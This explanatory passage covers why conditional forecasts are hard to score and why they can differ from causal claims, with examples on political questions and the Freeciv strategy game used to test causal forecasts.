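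Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a question counts only if its condition comes true. The political scientists gave a 60% chance that an announced suspension of habeas corpus would take effect for at least a day. But they put the chance that the president would announce one in 2027–2028 at only 4% to 11%, so we will probably never learn whether 60% was a good estimate. With conditions that unlikely, getting 100 scored answers would take about 900 to 2,500 questions. A registry can help by choosing conditions with a reasonable chance of coming true, and by recording the probability of the condition as a separate forecast, which can be scored whether or not the condition comes true.

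Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer a question about cause and effect. Alexander gives the example of whether electing Democrats would hurt the economy. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, it may still be bad after they win, whatever they do in office. One approach is to add conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system.

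Researchers cannot check the result against real events, because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won. The Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to learn the true effect of the change. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but expects that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts could be similar in both.
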